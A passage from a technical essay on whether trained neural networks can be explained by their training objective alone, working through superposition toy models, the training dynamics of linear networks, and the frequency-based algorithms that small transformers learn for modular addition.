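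If the two starting signs are random, half of all training runs end with the two features sharing a direction, however rare the features are. At *p* = 0.1, these runs have about nine times the loss of a network that gives the features opposite directions. In Sober's terms, the shared direction is a local equilibrium, so an explanation of the opposite directions would have to include the starting signs.

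That figure of one half does not carry over to the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, because their networks had a bias, which can alter the path of training. For their two-feature phase diagram, they varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and *p* from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Across the diagram, the trained networks changed abruptly from one arrangement to another, as the calculation predicted.

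That agreement is good evidence that the calculation captures the main trade-off. But discarding the worst network and averaging the others hides how often a single run misses the best arrangement. Shi and colleagues also point out that the trained phase diagrams show the solutions training reached, which nobody has proved optimal, and that the theoretical diagrams compare only selected candidates.

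In larger networks, the final loss can be very consistent. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) repeated several settings from ten random starts, and the differences in loss were too small to see on a graph. Extending training to 50,000 steps did not change the results. This consistency makes it unlikely that the loss depends much on luck, but ten networks could all stop at the same loss above the minimum. They could also reach the same loss with different features paired together, since features that are equally important and equally rare are interchangeable.

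Stopping too early can produce a misleading result. A replication in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found what looked like superposition in networks with as many dimensions as features, where the best solution gives every feature its own. The networks had trained for 1,500 steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. (Neurons that respond to several features can also persist after full training in networks with room to spare, for reasons a later section takes up.)

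### Polygons on the way down

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied what happens during training. They derived a formula for the loss in the case of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is active at a time. For two hidden dimensions, they proved that several regular polygons, with four to eight corners, are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Gradient descent slows down near such a point. It may stay there if the point is a minimum, or eventually leave if the loss decreases in some direction.

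With six features, a square stores four perfectly and drops two, for a loss of about 0.111. A pentagon stores five, with some interference between neighbours, and has a loss of 0.0687. Setting the bias for the sixth feature to that feature's average value lowers the pentagon's loss to 0.0618. A hexagon stores all six and has a loss of 0.0482.

Chen and colleagues found that training often moves through such arrangements in steps. The loss stays nearly level for a while, then drops suddenly as the directions rearrange. Someone who stopped training during a level stretch might mistake a neat pentagon for the optimum, even though its loss is over 40 per cent higher than the hexagon's.

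As training moves through these steps, the loss falls and the estimated local learning coefficient, a quantity described by Chen and colleagues, rises. The coefficient is lower when more of the weights can change without affecting the loss. It is 7 for a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature. The two weights and the bias for that feature can vary a little because the ReLU still keeps that feature's output at zero. The hexagon fixes all three, which raises the coefficient to 8.5.

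Chen and colleagues connect this order to Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights in light of the data. For a sample of *N* examples, the most probable region of weights is roughly the one that minimises

*NL* + λ log *N*,

where *L* is the lowest loss in that region and λ is its learning coefficient. With few examples the second term matters more, which can favour the pentagon. With many examples the first term dominates, and the hexagon wins. Chen and colleagues confirmed this switch by sampling weights according to their Bayesian probability.

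They then propose that a Bayesian switch of this kind underlies each sudden drop in the loss during training. The order of the steps fits that proposal, but gradient descent does not sample weights by their probability, and a network could also learn the simpler arrangement first because the slope of the loss leads there first. If training favours arrangements that leave more weights free, as the proposal implies, then a derivation that minimises only the loss omits part of the currency.

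Their classification of critical points is also incomplete, so it does not prove that no other arrangement of six features is better than the hexagon. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) takes a more general approach and reports that trained toy models use nearly all of their available capacity. Assuming that they use all of it, the paper proves that the features must divide into separate groups, with the directions in each group spread evenly through the dimensions they occupy, as in a regular polygon. It also argues that such arrangements are stable under gradient descent with very small steps. This stability helps explain why the shapes last once formed, but it does not show that most random starts lead to the best of them, since the shared direction in the two-feature network was stable too.

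### Networks that must also remember

*Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) extended the problem to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry their hidden values forward from each step to the next. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to output each input after a fixed delay. With no delay, this is the task Elhage and colleagues used. With a delay of three steps, the network has to hold each input while new ones arrive, so the same feature needs a different direction depending on how many steps ago it arrived.

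Sharma and colleagues split the expected loss of a linear network that stores one feature into four terms: the error in reproducing the right input at the right time, the interference from inputs that appear in the output at the wrong time, a term from pairs of inputs that are in memory together, and a correction for when the average input is not zero. With two hidden dimensions, the best solution is a spiral, in which each stored input rotates and shrinks at every step until it fades away.

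In a training run with a three-step delay, the loss again fell in stages. The network first lined up the directions for all ages with the output, then spread them out in order of age until they formed a spiral. The formula's expected loss closely matched the measured loss throughout.

Adding a ReLU to the output lets the network store more features. If inputs are rare, an input held for later output causes almost no error when its direction points away from the output, because the ReLU removes its negative contribution. The network can therefore store many such inputs in that half of the space. According to Shi and colleagues, when several features had to share two hidden dimensions, the selected solutions kept five features with no delay, arranged in the familiar pentagon. They kept three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps and one with any longer delay.

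These were selected solutions, however. Shi and colleagues report that only about 8 to 54 per cent of the trained networks, depending on the settings, showed the geometries that the paper analyses. The derivation may still be right about the best arrangement, but it cannot by itself explain why a particular network has that arrangement, because another network with the same task and number of dimensions may well not have it.

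The losses of the other 46 to 92 per cent would help to show whether training missed the optimum, as it did in the two-feature network without a bias, or whether several geometries were about equally good.

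## Linear networks, where the starting weights choose among equal solutions

In the two-feature network without a bias, training could stop at a suboptimal arrangement. In linear networks, almost every run reaches the lowest possible loss, but many settings of the weights share that loss, and the starting weights determine which one the network ends with.

A linear network has no ReLU or other nonlinear function, so extra layers do not let it compute anything a single layer could not. But they do change how it learns, and mathematicians can often describe its training exactly.

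### Two weights and one product

The smallest example is the earlier network in which two weights, here called *a* and *b*, act one after the other. If the correct output is *s* times the input, we can write the loss as

½(*s* − *ab*)².

Any pair with *ab* = *s* brings this to zero.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out which pair training reaches. They studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. If we choose the unit of time to suit, the weights change at the rates

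d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*), d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*).

The rate of change of *a*² is 2*a* times the first expression, and that of *b*² is 2*b* times the second. Both equal 2*ab*(*s* − *ab*), so the difference *a*² − *b*² never changes during training. If we call this difference *c*, the final weights must satisfy both *a*² − *b*² = *c* and *ab* = *s*, which gives

*a*² = ½[√(*c*² + 4*s*²) + *c*], *b*² = ½[√(*c*² + 4*s*²) − *c*].

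The table shows where training ends from five starting points when *s* = 4.

| Starting weights (*a*, *b*) | *a*² − *b*² | Final weights | Final product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (3, 0.1) | 8.99 | (3.24, 1.23) | 4 |
| (0.1, 3) | −8.99 | (1.23, 3.24) | 4 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (−2, −2) | 4 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The last start is exceptional because *a* = −*b*. From any such start, both weights shrink to zero and training stalls there, with a loss of 8. A random start has zero probability of falling exactly on this line. From any other start, the weights eventually move away from zero and reach a product of 4.

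The product therefore has an equilibrium explanation, because it meets Sober's condition that many starting points lead to the same end. The individual weights don't meet this condition, so to explain why the first weight is 3.24 and not 2, we have to cite the difference between the squares of the starting weights. Whether an equilibrium explanation is available depends on which property of the network we want to explain.

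Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, so it conserves *a*² − *b*² only approximately. A step of size η multiplies the difference by 1 − η²(*s* − *ab*)². With η = 0.01, the difference shrinks by less than 1 per cent over the whole run starting at (3, 0.1), so the final weights still depend on where they started.

### Strong patterns first

When a network has many inputs and outputs, each weight becomes a matrix, *W*₁ for the first layer and *W*₂ for the second. Saxe and colleagues use singular value decomposition to split the relation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the inputs with a pattern over the outputs, and its singular value *s* measures the strength of the pairing. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode independently, just as the two-weight network would learn with that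 mode's *s*.

If the two layers start with equal weights in a mode, their product *u* follows

*u*(*t*) = *s*e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + *s*/*u*₀),

where *u*₀ is its starting value. When *u*₀ is small, this is an S-shaped curve that stays almost flat, rises quickly and levels off at *s*. The mode reaches half its final strength at time ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1)/(2*s*), so stronger modes rise earlier.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applied this to networks that learn the properties of living things. Suppose a network has one input each for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly.

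The strongest mode, with *s* = 2.65, represents what all four items share. The next, with *s* = 1.73, separates animals from plants. Two modes with *s* = 1 separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. If every mode starts with weights of 0.1 in both layers, the modes reach half strength at times 1.05, 1.49 and 2.30. In a network with only one layer of weights, they would all reach half strength at about 0.69.

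This order produces a temporary error. The network learns what animals have in common before it learns what distinguishes a canary from a salmon, so its output for "a salmon can fly" rises to about 0.3 before falling to the correct value of zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to false beliefs that children hold for a while, such as that worms have bones. The error does not occur in the one-layer network, where the contributions of the modes cancel throughout training.

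We can't tell from the finished input-output map when the network learned each mode. A derivation of the best map would be just as correct if the network had learned all the modes at once, so to explain the order and timing, we have to follow the path of training.

The formula assumes carefully aligned starting weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximated the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly on the same task, although they warned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

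They also drew on an older result about narrow hidden layers. With two hidden units, the network in our example can keep only two of the four modes. Training can come to rest at any of the six possible pairs, but only the pair with the two strongest modes is stable, and there are no worse local minima. The choice of modes therefore has an equilibrium explanation too, unlike the opposite directions in the two-feature ReLU network, which depended on the starting signs.

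### The same outputs from different hidden layers

If the hidden layer is wide enough for all the modes, the objective determines the map from inputs to outputs but only loosely constrains the hidden activations. If we multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix *Q* and the second layer's by the inverse of *Q*, the two changes cancel at the output.

In the example with four living things, one solution uses four hidden units and copies each input to its own hidden unit. The second layer stores all the properties. Another solution divides the strength of each mode equally between the layers. Both solutions produce exactly the same outputs.

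Researchers often compare hidden layers by their representational similarity matrix, which lists the similarity of the activations for every pair of inputs. One measure of similarity multiplies the two sets of activations unit by unit and adds up the products. By this measure, the canary's similarity to the salmon is 0.59 in the balanced solution, and its similarity to the oak is 0.23. In the copying solution, both are zero. A researcher who looked only at the hidden layers might conclude that only the first network groups the animals together, although both networks produce identical outputs.

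Training from small random weights comes close to the balanced solution. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks with different small starting weights had nearly identical similarity matrices, although their individual hidden units responded differently. Two networks with large starting weights learned the same map as each other, but their similarity matrices differed. So when the starting weights are small, an equilibrium explanation accounts for the similarities but not for the activations of single units.

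Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula that covers every optimal setting of the weights in a two-layer linear network. These settings can produce very different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues chose one for which the activations of a set of items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

This freedom affects a common way of comparing networks, which is to test how well a linear regression predicts the hidden activations of one from those of another. Braun and colleagues found that the accuracy of the prediction depended mainly on which kind of optimal solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function.

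Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. The experiment shows that a derivation from the labels alone cannot explain the hidden layer, much as selection for white, thick, squat shells cannot explain why *Cerion* snails on different islands develop such shells in different ways. It does not show that training would reach these solutions, because Braun and colleagues built them deliberately.

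### Adding noise or a penalty

A theorist could reply that a fuller objective would pick out a single hidden representation. Braun and colleagues tested several candidates. Performance on new data does not pick one out, because in a linear network it depends only on the overall map. Random noise in the inputs does not either. It favours maps with smaller weights overall, but it increases error equally in any two networks that compute the same map.

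Noise in the weights themselves does make a difference. If we add independent random errors of variance σ² to the two weights in the small example, the expected loss at any solution becomes

½[σ²(*a*² + *b*²) + σ⁴].

The sum *a*² + *b*² is 8 at (2, 2) and about 12 at (3.24, 1.23), so small errors in the weights do roughly 50 per cent more damage at the second solution. Only (2, 2) and (−2, −2) minimise the sum among pairs whose product is 4.

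A penalty on large weights, which many engineers add to the loss, has a similar effect. Adding 0.01(*a*² + *b*²) lowers the best product slightly, to 3.98, and makes *a*² − *b*² decay towards zero instead of staying constant. The sizes of the two weights then have an equilibrium explanation, although their signs still depend on the starting weights. From (3, 0.1), the product gets close to 4 within half a unit of time, but *a*² − *b*² takes about 115 units to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value. If training stops when the loss levels off, the weights will still be unequal.

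For larger networks, Braun and colleagues proved that adding either weight noise or the penalty determines the similarity matrix uniquely, but leaves the hidden activations free to rotate or reflect as a whole. The two additions can select different matrices, because weight noise favours small hidden activations together with small output weights, whereas the penalty favours small weights in both layers. The matrices are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. In the network with four living things, the squared weights add up to 12.8 in the balanced solution and 16 in the copying solution. Rescaling the copying solution's layers can reduce its total only to 13.9.

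Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to such noise could explain why brains and artificial networks often develop similar representations. That is possible, but small starting weights lead to a nearly balanced solution without any noise or penalty. Balance in a trained network could therefore be a by-product of small starting weights, so it is not evidence that anything selected the network for robustness. Training otherwise similar networks from large weights, with and without noise, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

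### Unequal starts

Small starting weights are not enough to produce the sequence of S-shaped curves if one layer starts much larger than the other. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of two-layer linear networks in which

*W*₂ᵀ*W*₂ − *W*₁*W*₁ᵀ = λ*I*

at the start. Here *I* is the identity matrix, and λ plays the role of the difference between the squared weights in the small example. Like that difference, it stays constant during training.

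When λ is zero, the network learns strong modes before weak ones, which researchers call "rich" learning. When λ is very large, positive or negative, every mode approaches its final strength at nearly the same rate, and the order disappears. In this "lazy" learning, the layer that started large barely changes and shows little of the task's structure, while the layer that started small takes on that structure. An explanation of why a network learned animals and plants before canaries and salmon must therefore include its starting weights as well as the strengths of the modes.

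Dominé and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that the starting weights satisfy the equation exactly. They also show that a common random initialisation comes close to satisfying the equation in very wide networks, which makes the second assumption less artificial.

In the examples so far, the data have determined the whole map from inputs to outputs. When they do not, the starting weights can also affect what the network computes. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear network with several inputs and one hidden unit. The network multiplies each input by its own weight from a list *w*, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by another weight, *a*.

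Suppose the network has two inputs and a single training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a correct output of 2. The network fits this example whenever its two overall weights add up to 2. One network starts with *a* = 0.01 and *w* = (10, 0), and another starts with *a* = 10 and *w* = (0.01, 0). Both have overall weights of (0.1, 0) at the start, so they initially compute the same function.

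In the first network, training changes almost only *a*, so the overall weights keep their direction and end near (2, 0). In the second, training mostly changes *w*, and the overall weights end near (1.05, 0.95). Both networks give the correct answer on the training example, but on the input (0, 1), the first outputs almost zero and the second outputs about 0.95.

In this case, even the map lacks an equilibrium explanation that covers both starts. Kunin and colleagues proved that training strikes a compromise between the smallest overall weights that fit the data and the direction in which the overall weights started, and that the balance between the layers sets the terms of the compromise. This is one form of implicit bias. (In networks that classify, a related bias favours a large margin between the score of the correct answer and the scores of the others.)

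In linear networks, only balanced starts led to rapid rich learning, but an unequal start can have a different effect in networks with ReLUs. Kunin and colleagues found that in two-layer ReLU networks with small starting weights overall, larger starting weights in the second layer sped up the learning of useful features. When they trained such networks to imitate a smaller one, those that started with larger second-layer weights aligned their first-layer directions with the smaller network's, while those that started with larger first-layer weights did not.

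The training method can also affect which solution a network reaches. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four kinds of small nonlinear network on handwritten digits. They used 75 random starts for each of two methods and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. One method was gradient descent on small random batches of images, and the other also used information about the curvature of the loss. The second method's solutions were farther apart, with higher loss along the paths between them. They also had lower training losses, so the two sets of solutions did not fit the training data equally well, as the solutions of a linear network do. But when Yu and Morozov used the weights from the point in each run with the lowest loss on new images, both methods performed about equally well on those images, and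 their solutions still differed in the same way.

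## Networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. On a clock, *p* is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The task is useful for comparing explanations because one group of researchers worked out how a trained network computes the answer, and another derived much of the same structure from a training objective.

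### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its input is *a*, *b* and an equals sign. A step called attention combines information from these positions, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons follows. The network then scores every possible answer *c*, and the highest-scoring *c* is its answer.

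They used *p* = 113 and trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The trained network places each number *n* on a circle at the angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and represents the point by its cosine and sine. The whole number *k* is the frequency. Attention and the neurons then combine the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

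cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*),

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

This gives the point for *a* + *b*. Numbers that differ by *p* share a point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. To score an answer *c*, the last layer turns the point back by the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of the resulting angle, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer.

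For example, let *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, so the correct answer is 2. At frequency 1, the two numbers lie at about 257 and 206 degrees. The cosines of these angles are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum of the angles. These are the coordinates of the point at 103 degrees, where the number 2 lies. The table shows the scores for each answer.

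| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 added | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

A single frequency is enough to get the right answer, but only by a small margin. With *p* = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The wrong answers that score highly differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

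### Removing frequencies from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The map from the neurons to the scores lay almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the cosine and sine of a single frequency accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation.

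A network can contain waves without using them, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation and measured the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability.

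Four more networks with the same design but different random starts used the same method with three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Other networks trained with the same type of penalty on large weights used two to five. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used up to nine, and the formula described some of them less well.

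### Why a low loss does not pick a solution

The training objective was cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. This loss can approach zero but never reach it. In the example with all three frequencies, the loss is 0.17, and doubling every score lowers it to 0.005 without changing the answers. Multiplying the scores from frequency 1 alone by a large enough number also brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. So the loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights, and every network that answers correctly can keep lowering it by scaling up its weights.

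To reduce the loss to 0.001, we must multiply the one-frequency scores by about 20 but the three-frequency scores by only about 2.5. The smallest gap between the correct answer's score and a wrong answer's score largely determines the multiplier.

Nanda and colleagues limited this growth with weight decay, which acts much like the penalty on large weights in the linear networks, and found that their networks didn't grok without it or a similar restraint. They argue that memorising more training pairs takes larger weights, whereas the weights needed for the wave method stay about the same size. With *p* = 53, where there are fewer pairs to memorise, networks with the usual weight decay never generalised, but networks with five times as much did. With *p* = 401 and 30 per cent of the pairs, the networks generalised immediately. We would expect these changes if the currency includes the size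 of the weights as well as the loss.

Training can also favour some solutions without any explicit penalty. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the margin, the smallest gap between the correct score and the best wrong score over all the training examples. Larger weights increase this gap automatically, so they divided by the appropriate power of the weights' overall length to get a normalised margin. Their theorem has three main conditions:

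- Multiplying all the weights by a number *α* multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of *α*. Such networks are called homogeneous. ReLU networks without biases are an example.
- The loss falls off exponentially as the margin grows, as cross-entropy does.
- At some point in training, the loss becomes low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly.

Under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalised margin then never decreases. If the direction of the weights converges, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin. The theorem also covers gradient descent in finite steps if the network is smooth and the steps are small enough.

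A point can satisfy the first-order conditions without being the maximum, just as the pentagon had zero slope without being the best arrangement of six features. The normalised margin also grows slowly. When Lyu and Li trained networks on handwritten digits with a constant step size, it was still rising after 10,000 passes through the data. Increasing the step size as the loss fell made the margin several times larger in the same number of passes.

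The theorem does not cover the transformer, because attention is not homogeneous and Nanda and colleagues used a modified form of gradient descent with weight decay. When they trained a network without weight decay, it memorised the training pairs and showed no sign of forming the wave method. Training may have been biased towards large margins there too, but the network did not generalise before the run ended.

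### From the largest margin to waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which network has the largest possible margin on modular addition. They replaced the transformer with a simpler design that has one hidden layer, no biases and neurons that square their input. Each neuron adds

(*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))² *w*(*c*)

to the score of answer *c*, where *u*, *v* and *w* are lists of *p* weights that training can set freely. (This *w* is a list of weights, not the angle used earlier.)

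The margin is meaningful only when the network's size is fixed. Size here is the *L*₂,₃ norm of the weights, which is the cube root of a sum over neurons, where each neuron contributes the cubed length of its combined list of weights. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so at a fixed norm a network neither gains nor loses output by spreading the same computation over more neurons.

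The derivation starts by maximizing the average gap, which is easier than maximizing the margin. The margin is the smallest gap over all inputs and wrong answers, so it cannot exceed the average gap. If a network has the largest possible average gap and all its gaps are equal, no network can have a larger margin.

The average gap is the sum of the neurons' separate contributions, so Morwani and colleagues could optimise one neuron at a time. They split *u*, *v* and *w* into waves of different frequencies and found that each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in the three lists, provided the waves line up. If a neuron divides its squared length equally between two frequencies, each contributes (1/2)^{3/2} as much as a single frequency would, for a total of 71 per cent. The best neuron therefore has a single frequency, with equal strength in all three lists.

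The remaining step is to combine such neurons so that all the gaps are equal. Two neurons can use squares to compute the products that the trigonometric identities need, because (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*xy*. In the earlier example, the cosines are −0.22 and −0.90. The squares of their sum and difference are 1.26 and 0.46, and subtracting the second square from the first and dividing by 4 gives 0.20, the product of the cosines. Eight neurons per frequency are enough to produce cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). When *p* is an odd prime, there are (*p* − 1)/2 different frequencies, so the full construction needs 4(*p* − 1) neurons, or 448 for *p* = 113.

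When all the frequencies have equal strength, every wrong answer gets the same score, as in the last column of the table. Morwani and colleagues proved that any network with the maximum margin uses every frequency, and that each of its active neurons uses only one. The proof requires an odd prime *p*, at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons and a training set that contains every pair.

Requiring the maximum margin rules out at least one network that fits all the data, a lookup table built with the same design. Morwani and colleagues describe this network, which has two neurons for each pair of inputs that output the correct answer for that pair and do nothing for any other. It has no preferred frequencies. Even with its weights scaled as favourably as possible, its margin for *p* = 113 is only about 13 per cent of the maximum. Its disadvantage grows roughly with the square root of *p*.

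None of this shows that training finds the maximum. Morwani and colleagues rely on a theorem by Colin Wei and others about networks that minimise the loss plus a penalty on the weights. As the penalty becomes very small, the margin of these networks approaches the maximum. The theorem applies only to networks that reach this minimum, so the optimisation assumption needs separate evidence.

Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo *p* = 71, using a penalty based on the *L*₂,₃ norm. Its margin approached the calculated maximum. Almost every neuron used a single frequency, and the neurons were spread fairly evenly over all the frequencies. The researchers had to double the step size ten times during training because the slope of the loss becomes extremely small once the answers are right. A ReLU network with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which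 their proof does not cover, also used all the frequencies, but only about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's strength was in one frequency.

The same method applies to other tasks. In one, the network had to report whether the number of negative values among four relevant inputs was even or odd, while ignoring six other inputs. The maximum margin requires weights of equal size on the relevant inputs and zero on the rest, and a trained network's weights came close to this.

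### Five frequencies instead of fifty-six

If the derivation applied directly to the transformer, we would expect all 56 frequencies for *p* = 113, but the main network used five. The derivation's other prediction, that each neuron uses mostly one frequency, fits the transformer well.

The choice of norm may account for part of the difference. Suppose a network of squaring neurons used only the transformer's five frequencies, with equal strength and eight neurons for each. Its margin under the *L*₂,₃ norm would be about 48 per cent of the maximum, because the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores at least 0.94 at three of the five frequencies. But if we instead fix the sum of the squared weights, which ordinary weight decay keeps small, the five-frequency network has about 1.6 times the margin of the network with all 56 frequencies.

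The ranking reverses because a squaring neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights. With the sum of squares fixed, a few neurons with large weights produce more total output than many with small ones, and this outweighs the narrower gaps. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the output grows only with the square of the weights, so ordinary weight decay gives no such advantage to a few large neurons. That fits the even spread of frequencies in Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network. The transformer passes its input through more layers of weights, which could favour concentration again. This is a hypothesis, because the calculation covers only squaring neurons. A simple test would be to train the same squaring network with each penalty and count the frequencies.

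Lyu and Li also measure size by the Euclidean norm of the weights, so their theorem does not lead to the solution that Morwani and colleagues derived, even for a network that meets all the theorem's conditions. A theorist who says that training "maximises the margin" has to specify the norm, much as a biologist has to specify the currency in an optimality model.

A norm that treats all the numbers alike could not explain why the transformer used frequency 14 rather than 15. When *p* is prime, we can relabel every number *n* as the remainder of *kn* when divided by *p*, for any *k* from 1 to *p* − 1. This keeps correct sums correct but swaps the frequencies around, so across all the pairs the task gives no frequency an advantage over another. The choice must come from something that breaks the symmetry, such as the random starting weights or the random sample of training pairs. In Nanda and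 colleagues' runs, the frequencies differed between random starts. To separate the two influences, one could hold the starting weights fixed while changing the sample, then do the reverse.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that represent numbers as waves can add them in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues used the name "clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and described an alternative called "pizza". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues also showed that one network can use several methods in parallel.

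The clock multiplies cosines and sines to rotate one point by the angle of the other, while the pizza starts from the average of the two points. In the example with *p* = 7, the points for 5 and 4 lie at 257 and 206 degrees, so their midpoint lies at 231 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 463 degrees, which is one full turn plus 103 degrees, the angle for 2.

Unlike the clock, the midpoint method gives a weak signal when the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 5 is 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 4 and 5. A second frequency can help, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency may be close together at another. At frequency 2, the midpoint of 1 and 5 is 0.90 from the centre. We can therefore tell the methods apart by checking whether the network's confidence depends on the difference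 between *a* and *b*.

Whether a network has attention affects which method it learns. The clock multiplies waves, and Nanda and colleagues found that two of their transformer's four attention heads helped compute the products. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that models without attention can learn methods that do not rely on the trigonometric identities. Morwani and colleagues describe the alternatives as still based on waves. These accounts are compatible if the networks all represent numbers as points on a circle but combine the points differently.

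How different the methods are also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the solutions. The squaring networks make this somewhat plausible, because each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, as in the pizza method, but pairs of neurons together produce the products that the clock method needs. Someone who examined single neurons might therefore name the method differently from someone who examined the whole layer. But the dependence on *a* − *b* is a real difference in behaviour, even if the methods share an abstract description.

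The dispute matters for optimality arguments because they depend on which alternatives are compared. For example, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two families of circuits matter for the loss in modular addition, one that generalises and one that memorises. Comparing these two may be enough to explain why a network stops memorising. To explain why a transformer uses the clock, we would also have to compare the clock with the pizza, under the constraints of that transformer's design.

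### What each explanation answers

We can use the mechanistic account to predict the effects of changing the trained transformer. Removing frequency 14 will damage it, but removing frequency 15 will not. We cannot predict this from Morwani and colleagues' theorem, because it does not specify which frequencies a network will contain if it has only a few.

But we could describe every part of the transformer and still not know why it uses waves, because the description would be the same whether waves were the only way to add or one of thousands. The derivation compares waves with the alternatives, including the lookup table, and shows why they are better for networks of squaring neurons under a particular norm. From the derivation, we can also learn which changes to the training conditions should matter, which we could not learn by removing parts from a finished network. For instance, changing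 the penalty may change the best number of frequencies, even if the task and the data stay the same.

Neither account by itself explains the delay before the transformer generalised, but the mechanism let Nanda and colleagues track the network during it. At each stage, they scored the network using only its five final frequencies, then scored it on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. After about 1,400 passes through the data, the first score began to improve and the second, which had been improving, began to get worse. Both changes came thousands of passes before the network did well on unseen pairs. The wave method was forming gradually while the memorised answers were still in place. After about 9,400 passes, the weights shrank sharply, the memorised answers disappeared and performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved. Even with these measures, Nanda and colleagues could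 not predict when the improvement would come.

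## Neurons with several meanings that the objective did not require

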